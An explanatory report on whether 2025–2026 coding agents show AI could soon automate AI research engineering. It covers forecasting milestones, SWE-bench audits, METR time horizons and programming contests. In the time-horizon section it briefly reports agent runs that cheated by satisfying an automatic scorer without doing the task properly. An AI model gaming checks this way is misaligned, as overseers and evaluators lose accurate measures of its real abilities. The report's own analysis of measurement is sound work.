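# Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 as evidence on when AI could automate AI research engineering

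## Research engineering and the milestones forecasters use

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that edits files, runs code and tests, and works through a programming job in many steps without a person directing each one. During 2025 and 2026, such agents went from helping programmers to writing most of the code at some AI laboratories. Forecasters paid attention because AI laboratories are largely software organisations. An agent that can write ordinary software may also be able to do research engineering, which includes writing experiment code, running training and evaluations, preparing data, building infrastructure and debugging. AI might then begin to speed up its own improvement. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build their own more capable successors.

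### One job, from request to merged code

Suppose a researcher has a script that scores AI models on a set of test questions, and the script crashes whenever one of the saved model files is missing. She asks a coding agent, in ordinary English, to skip missing files, list them at the end, and change nothing else. The agent is a language model plus a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. It first searches the codebase for the script and the functions it calls, then runs the script with one file removed to reproduce the crash. It edits a few lines, adds a small test that would have caught the fault, and runs the project's whole test suite.

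The edit breaks something else, perhaps a second script that relied on the old behaviour. The error message goes back to the model, which revises the edit and runs the tests again. Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. A colleague or a second agent reads it and asks for a clearer log message. The researcher approves the result and merges it, after which everyone at the lab runs the new version.

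The researcher said what she wanted and judged the result. In between, the agent could iterate unattended because the tests clearly passed or failed.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. In one of the simpler projects, an OpenAI model replaced the outdated installation process of cyvcf2, a library for reading genetic data. In another, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from one machine-learning framework to another. A third project rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic sequence to places in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on the same 10,000 fragments, and the results agreed in more than 99.8 percent of cases. New research ideas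 can rarely be checked this way because they seldom have an older program to compare against. Across the eight projects, the agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so much of the human effort moved from writing code to checking it.

### What people at an AI lab do

Writing code is only part of the work at a lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work as a series of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

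Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tried to list this work task by task. Its earlier report, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, observed that groups building tests of AI research ability had picked tasks piecemeal, based on what seemed intuitively relevant. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. For the nearest occupation to an AI researcher, its first listed task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything done at a lab. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, in six phases, for AI research alone. OpenAI has since used the same phases to sort its researchers' use of agents.

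| Phase | What it covers | Research engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | No |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The specifications only |
| Build | Code and datasets | Yes |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Yes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Only where it is debugging |
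| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | No |

The right-hand column applies the opening paragraph's definition of research engineering, whose boundaries are a matter of judgement. For instance, working out whether a strange experimental result comes from faulty code or a faulty idea is both engineering and science.

For example, Epoch AI's Run phase consists of monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters of chips working and well used, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Much of this work is not programming in the everyday sense, though it is all engineering.

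Each task on the list also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Repairing the crashing script would rate about a 4. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. It also notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss.

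People who use agents every day already distinguish between Build and Design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote all his code by hand until recently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he now has AI finish experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. He still would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

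### Superhuman Coder, Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher

The first milestone that forecasters widely used came with AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the scenario's estimates of when this milestone, called the Superhuman Coder, would be reached. A Superhuman Coder is an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, on 5 percent of its computing budget. Each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means the time taken per task, so an agent need not type or "think" 30 times faster. The tasks include those within any human researcher's specialism.

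A lab with 200 research engineers would thus have to be able to run 6,000 agents on a twentieth of its computing power, and a job that takes its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent one. With 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, the lab would get 900 times the output of a staff made up entirely of engineers as good as its best one. This is a very high bar for quantity, but the definition covers implementing experiments and leaves out the important work of coming up with them and deciding which to run first. It also does not require research taste, which is the judgement of which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing, though Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least as much of it as a median researcher at a leading lab.

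In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group responsible for AI 2027, published a new model with a different main milestone for coding. *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, again using 5 percent of the company's computing power. The milestone is reached when a present-day company with the AI and no human coders would progress as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes this more plainly as the point when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

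The test requires only that human engineers have become less valuable than agents, not that they have become useless. A company could pass it and still keep every engineer, since engineers and agents together may well do better than either alone.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone adds research taste to the requirements for an Automated Coder. In the December 2025 model, the AI must match the taste of a research staff in which every member is as skilled as the company's top researcher, using 1 percent of the company's computing power. This allowance is smaller than the one for coding because labs currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the milestone in everyday terms as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have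 the best human researchers in the world working without AI. An Automated Coder, by contrast, has to match only the engineers a company actually employs.

The AI Futures Project says its Automated Coder milestone differs from the Superhuman Coder in having a weaker efficiency requirement. The group also loosened its researcher milestone, which had previously required the equivalent of the best researchers sped up 30 times and copied 30 times over. It may have preferred the lower bar because of how its model is structured. The model treats coding and research taste as separate skills and starts a new stage once coding no longer needs people. After that, further gains in coding matter less and less because the lab runs short of computing power for experiments, so a 900-fold surplus of coding labour is not a particular turning point in the model.

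The switch from Superhuman Coder to Automated Coder makes forecasts from 2025 and 2026 harder to compare. AI systems would normally reach the Automated Coder level first, so a forecast made in 2026 for that milestone can make timelines look shorter than a 2025 forecast for Superhuman Coder, even if nobody has changed their mind about how fast AI is progressing. The forecasters' dates did move, in both directions, but measuring by how much requires comparing forecasts for the same milestone.

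Neither coding milestone matches research engineering as described in Epoch AI's phases. Keeping a training run going through a hardware fault is part of research engineering, but it is unclear whether it counts as "coding". A forecasting model with only two skills has to put such work under one of them or leave it out.

### From benchmark scores to faster progress

Much of the public evidence about coding agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. For this evidence to support the claim that AI will soon speed up AI progress, agents that do well on benchmark coding must also do well on real coding, then on research engineering, and then on research as a whole. Better research labour must then make models improve faster.

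Lifland and Jurkovic were unusually explicit about the early part of this chain. One of their two methods starts from the date when AI systems saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. They then list what a system would still have to learn before it could do a lab's coding. It would first have to change code spread over files totalling more than 500,000 lines, then work from a vague description of the goal, without the tests that made it so easy to hand over the repair of the crashing script. After that, it would have to handle several projects at once in codebases that depend on each other, then the particular projects that leading labs pursue, and finally meet the required speed and cost.

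They estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would close each gap. Jurkovic's median for working without supplied tests was 3 months and Lifland's was 6, while professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated about 18. Lifland's range ran from under one month to 45. They acknowledged having little data for most of these gaps.

Their other method avoids the list by extrapolating time horizons, but it needs a judgement just as large. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. To turn a rising time horizon into a date, a forecaster must say how long a horizon a Superhuman Coder would need. For the same forecast and task suite, Lifland chose a median of 10 years and Jurkovic chose 1.5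 months. Sixteen months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the labs' internal data already show that benchmark-based forecasts overstate what agents can do in real research.

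Each link can fail separately. An agent might pass every benchmark and still struggle in a large, badly documented codebase. It might handle ordinary software well but be of little help when a training run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong. It might do all of a lab's engineering while people still choose every experiment, which would leave the Decide phase and much of Design and Analyse unchanged. And a lab with excellent automated researchers might still be held back by a shortage of computing power. A weak link does not refute the final claim, though, because evidence can bear directly on any link. A direct measurement of how fast a lab's models are improving would count regardless of benchmark results, although someone would have to work out how much of the change was due to AI.

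The most noticed lab figures tend to concern the early links, because a company can count code and agent use far more easily than it can measure progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to its September report, separates the inputs to research (agents, data, human labour and computing power) from the research process and its outputs, which are improvements in what models can do. OpenAI had already warned in September that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its figures for agent use.

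Labour uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it. Pace of progress is how fast a lab's models improve compared with an earlier period, and it can barely change while labour uplift rises.

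## Software engineering benchmarks and their saturation

During 2024 and 2025, AI companies usually cited SWE-bench scores to support their claims about coding ability. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark, which consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. Earlier coding tests had mostly set small, self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. How well benchmark results predict agents' performance on real programming work therefore depends a good deal on what SWE-bench measures.

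### One task, from bug report to score

Django, a framework for building websites, is one of the 12 Python projects that supply the tasks. Someone reported that its login function queried the database even when nobody had entered a username. The accepted fix added two lines that make the function stop immediately if the username or password is missing. In the benchmark, a model receives the report and a copy of Django from just before the fix, and has to write a fix.

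Two sets of hidden tests then determine whether it succeeded. The first fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and no person reads its code.

Jimenez and colleagues found these tasks by filtering about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests, then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix. They discarded a task if the software would not install or if no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The method needs hardly any human labour, but its weakness is that it grades every answer with tests written to check one particular fix.

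The average codebase has about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files, while the average human fix changes about 33 lines in fewer than two files. Much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the larger jobs on Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps, such as changes that run through hundreds of thousands of lines or through several projects at once.

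### The rise in scores

In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks, with a much weaker setup than a coding agent. The researchers used a keyword search to choose files, pasted them into the prompt and asked for a fix in a single response. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of a word), the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8 percent of the tasks, and cutting those files down to the lines around the eventual edit raised this to 5.9 percent.

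OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, in August 2024. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests. By early 2025 leading models could complete 40 to 52 percent of these on their own. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the best score was about 64 percent in April 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario came out, and about 75 percent in August, compared with the 85 percent forecast in the scenario.

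By February 2026 the leading score was 80.9 percent, only 6 points higher than six months before. Scores have since come close to 100 percent, but faults in the tasks make these later gains hard to interpret.

### OpenAI's two audits

To find out whether the slowdown reflected the limits of the models or of the benchmark, OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

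The most common fault was tests that required details the task description never mentioned. In one task, users of the code-checking tool pylint ask for its diagrams to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer chose, so an equally good solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

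About 82 tasks (59.4 percent of 138), or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, so the February 2026 score of 80.9 percent was already near the practical ceiling. To score close to 100 percent, a model would also have to pass dozens of tests that reject many correct answers.

One likely explanation OpenAI found is that developers had trained their models on the answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies use public code as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1.

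OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task to see whether they could reproduce the solutions from memory. All three did so for some tasks. Given the task's identifier and a fragment of the login bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the accepted fix, including the exact condition in its two added lines. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from a fix to an astronomy library.

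The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth about 6 points on the benchmark, as much as the leading score had gained in six months. Earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks, so this does not show that the gain came from memorised answers. The questioning shows that models can reproduce certain solutions, but not how many of their ordinary passes depended on this. However, OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data.

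Epoch AI had been much more confident in the benchmark, estimating that 5 to 10 percent of its tasks were flawed. Its confidence rested partly on the benchmark including only issues whose fixes the maintainers had merged. The maintainers had merged the pylint fix too, however. A merge is good evidence that the original fix worked, but little evidence that the tests would accept a different one.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has 500, all in Python. OpenAI had also found fewer and milder signs that models had trained on the answers to Pro than to Verified. The leading score on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

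In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro as well and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
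|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 (public set) |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | About 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Leading score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks are broken. Some of its tests are too strict, as in Verified, but others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered such weak tests the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent.

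The scores suggest that models were passing broken tasks. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 72.6 percent, so more than 7 points of the leading score must have come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 14 points did. Lenient tests and correct guesses about unstated requirements probably each account for some of these points, but the total does not show how many.

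Neither audit shows that the models are bad at programming, and where tests rejected correct work, the models were better than their scores. But the claim that coding is "solved" needs a benchmark that correctly separates finished work from unfinished work, and neither Verified nor Pro does this at scores high enough to support the claim. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, and that OpenAI did not recommend a replacement this time.

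### Would the maintainers merge it?

Even a fair test cannot reject code for being long-winded or for ignoring a project's conventions. To measure how much this matters, METR (2026) had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 AI-written patches covering 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They reviewed the patches as they normally would, except that METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

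Maintainers do not always agree about whether a patch is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68 percent, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34 percent of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Maintainers rejected some patches for style, and others because they did not fix the reported problem or broke something else.

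The reasons for rejection changed between models in ways the pass rate doesn't show. Claude Opus 4 did barely better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on acceptance, but many of its failures shifted from failing the tests to only having poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. This looks like real progress towards mergeable work, although the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers the evidence for this slower growth weak, and the difference largely disappeared when it left out GPT-5.

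METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each had a single attempt, whereas human contributors get comments and revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. All five models are more than a year old, so the study is more useful for interpreting test scores in general than for judging current agents.

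In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the samples differ. OpenAI examined the tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be concentrated. A test can also be unfair even when the patch it rejects is wrong, so unfair tests lower scores only once models can write correct patches that the tests reject.

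### Newer tests of coding and of whole jobs

Benchmark developers have responded with harder tests. Terminal-Bench, now at version 4.0, tests agents on work done through a computer's command line, and Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests them on long programming jobs. A third, FrontierCode 2.0, comes from the AI company Cognition. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its everyday model GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A gap this small could mean that both models are close to the top of the scale, or that the cheaper model is about as good at coding.

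Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch's work is research and analysis rather than software engineering, so this is indirect evidence about coding.

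### Time horizons and the 16-hour limit

A percentage score cannot go above 100, but METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, because it measures the length of the tasks that a model can do. Forecasters rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

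METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the model behind the curve is

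ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

where *a* reflects how able the agent is and *b* how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is *t* = e^(*a*/*b*).

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. These two points imply a *b* of about 0.8, and therefore roughly a one-in-four chance of success on an eight-hour task. Results varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

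The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the codebase would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon could correspond to much less than two hours of work for an experienced engineer at an AI lab.

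A shortage of long tasks limits these measurements. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The warning appeared on the day METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at "at least" 16 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, was about 12 hours, within the reliable range.

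When an agent succeeds on nearly every task, the results contain little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The fitted curve has to extend past the longest tasks, so small changes in the results can move the estimate a long way. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted runs in which the agent cheated, meaning it satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task properly. The estimate was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, so neither number is much use to a forecaster.

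Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR would need 4,800 hours of skilled labour to time three people on each of forty tasks that take a working week.

Equal steps on the scale may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and that the relationship is roughly linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch probably explains some of the early growth in the chart, but it gives less reason to doubt the growth from 30 minutes upwards.

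METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

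Part of the reason may be how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, and such tasks are also convenient for benchmarks. Naam argues that benchmarks therefore favour clear-cut tasks over the messiness of actual work, even in computer science. If so, scores on automatically graded coding tasks would overstate how well models can do the rest of a research engineer's job, and longer tasks alone would not correct this.

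METR's new judgement tasks give some support to this. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a routine part of the work at a lab. METR's researchers scored the results and found none of them useful.

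## The programming contests of 2025

Programming contests avoid one of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench, where models had seen some of the answers during training, because organisers write new problems for each contest and keep them secret until it starts. Strong human competitors also work on the same problems within the same time limit. Between July and September 2025, OpenAI's systems took part in three leading contests, with scores that would have placed them second, sixth and first. The strength of this evidence depends on who checked the results and how much computing each entry used.

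### The International Olympiad in Informatics

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who work alone for five hours on each of two days. For each problem, they write a program that must give correct answers on hidden tests within time and memory limits. A program that handles only the easier cases earns partial marks. IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025) describe the limits as generous, for example double what the expected solution needs, so the hard part is finding a fast enough method, and polishing the code matters less.

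OpenAI's system competed online in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). Five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. A year earlier, OpenAI's entry had reached the 49th percentile.

The ranking comes from Sheryl Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, and the IOI could not vouch for how the remote entries were produced. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that one company competed on site under supervision, while four took part remotely and might have had human help. The minutes don't name the companies, but OpenAI's online entry was presumably one of the four. OpenAI was also a new sponsor of the olympiad. Several national delegations were angry about the lack of transparency,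 although a solid majority said in a straw poll that they were "mostly okay" with going ahead.

### The ICPC World Finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. At the 2025 final in Baku on 4 September, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only completely correct solutions counted, and speed also affected the ranking. The best team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11.

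Google's entry was an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, which would have placed it second. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work using all the attempts.

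One of the ten, Problem C, defeated every university team. It asks how far to open each duct in a network so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Since ducts can be partly open, there are infinitely many settings to consider. Gemini gave each reservoir a weight for how much to favour it. For any fixed weights, a standard technique (dynamic programming) finds the best setting of the ducts. If *f*ᵢ is the flow into reservoir *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the minimax theorem gives

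max over settings of (min *f*ᵢ) = min over weights of (max over settings of Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)

The left side is the goal of making the slowest reservoir fill as fast as possible. The right side is easier to compute because the worst set of weights is at the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped function. Gemini found it with nested ternary searches, which repeatedly discard a third of the remaining range. The program is fairly short once someone has spotted the idea.

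OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that its first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. That makes 20 in total. Gemini used 17 for its ten problems, according to a competitor commenting on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings (2025).

The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but it did not review the system that produced them. OpenAI's submissions went straight to an official ICPC judge, who assessed them alongside the students' work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. There is therefore good evidence that the answers were right, but much less evidence about the effort needed to produce them. Some Codeforces commenters suspected that OpenAI had looser conditions than Google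 because it used a separate test environment. Another asked how many solutions each system had generated and tested before submitting one. Neither company said how much computing it used, so a system may have discarded thousands of programs before submitting a correct one.

### AtCoder's heuristic final

The Japanese contest site AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its finals in Tokyo each year. The finals have an algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, and a heuristic division, where contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem too large to solve perfectly.

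The heuristic final on 16 July 2025 lasted ten hours and consisted of a single problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Between 10 and 100 robots start on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its own destination. Before the robots move, the program can add walls and sort the robots into groups that obey the same commands. It must then move every robot to its destination in as few commands as possible, with a penalty of 100 points for each square between a robot's final position and its destination. A wall can help by stopping one robot while the rest of its group keeps moving.

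Contestants could submit once every five minutes, or about 120 times in ten hours. As a further safeguard, the ranking shown during the contest was provisional and based on 50 test cases, while the final ranking used 2,000 new ones, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). On each case a program earned up to a billion points, depending on how close it came to the best result by any competitor.

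Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points. OpenAI's entry came second with about 1.65 trillion, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The maximum was 2 trillion, so Dębiak earned roughly 90 percent of the available points and OpenAI's entry about 82 percent. The AI ran without human help for the full ten hours and led for much of the contest before Dębiak overtook it.

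AtCoder ran the scoring itself and published detailed standings that include OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. This makes the result better documented than the IOI one. heise online reports that everyone worked on identical AtCoder hardware, but that doesn't show how much computing OpenAI used to run the model itself.

### General models and contest specialists

At the 2024 IOI, OpenAI used a complex system tuned heavily for the contest. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI replaced it with an ensemble of general reasoning models and a light program that chose which answers to submit. The best of these models had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI also said it had trained nothing specifically for the ICPC, where it used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Pachocki (2025) attributed all of that summer's results to general reasoning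 models from OpenAI's main research programme, but heise online called the AtCoder entry a specially adapted model comparable to o3.

The difference matters to forecasters because a medal won by a specialised system mostly shows how well a lab can prepare for one event. A general model that wins may be able to use the same ability to debug a training run or write an evaluation, and that ability should improve as the lab's ordinary models do. The simpler method also did far better than the specialised one had a year earlier, which suggests the gain came largely from the underlying models.

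A model described as general may have had a lot of practice at this kind of problem. Google used reinforcement learning to train Gemini on some of the hardest coding problems available, with feedback on the results. So a model that nobody prepared for a particular contest may still be much better at contests than at work that has no automatic check.

### The 2026 finals and a forecast that was too low

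In July 2026 OpenAI entered both divisions of the AtCoder finals and won both. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who beat the AI and finished first, but nobody won it.

For the two-day heuristic contest, the organisers picked a problem about stage lighting that they thought would favour people. Programs placed mirrors, splitters and absorbers on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different brightness levels, with at most 200 changes of parts. That limit ruled out rebuilding the stage for each level, so contestants had to design a structure that could produce many levels with few changes. *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*, an article by 안 for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that OpenAI's system scored close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. A ratio of scores is hard to interpret in a contest like this.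 Dębiak's guess that humans would have needed at least a few more days to catch up, reported in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), is a more useful measure.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the entry as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small program that let it use more computing on each problem. It took about three hours to solve the fourth problem, and nearly six hours and five wrong submissions to solve the fifth. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said that six months earlier the team's system could not have solved most of the set.

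AI experts had expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters what score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems grouped by difficulty. The median expert forecast 14 percent for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, already in use in December 2025, has scored 33 percent on one problem set. Sets differ in difficulty, so one result does not show exactly how far off the experts were, but a score more than twice the forecast is hard to explain by an easy set alone.

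### A contest problem and a research engineering job

A medal in one of these contests is good evidence that a system can solve hard, well-defined algorithmic problems. Research engineering lacks most of the features that make contests easy to run.

| | IOI or ICPC problem | Heuristic final | Research engineering job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Complete and exact | Exact rules and scoring formula | Often vague; finding out what is wanted is part of the job |
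| Length | Several problems in five hours | One problem in ten hours or two days | Hours to weeks |
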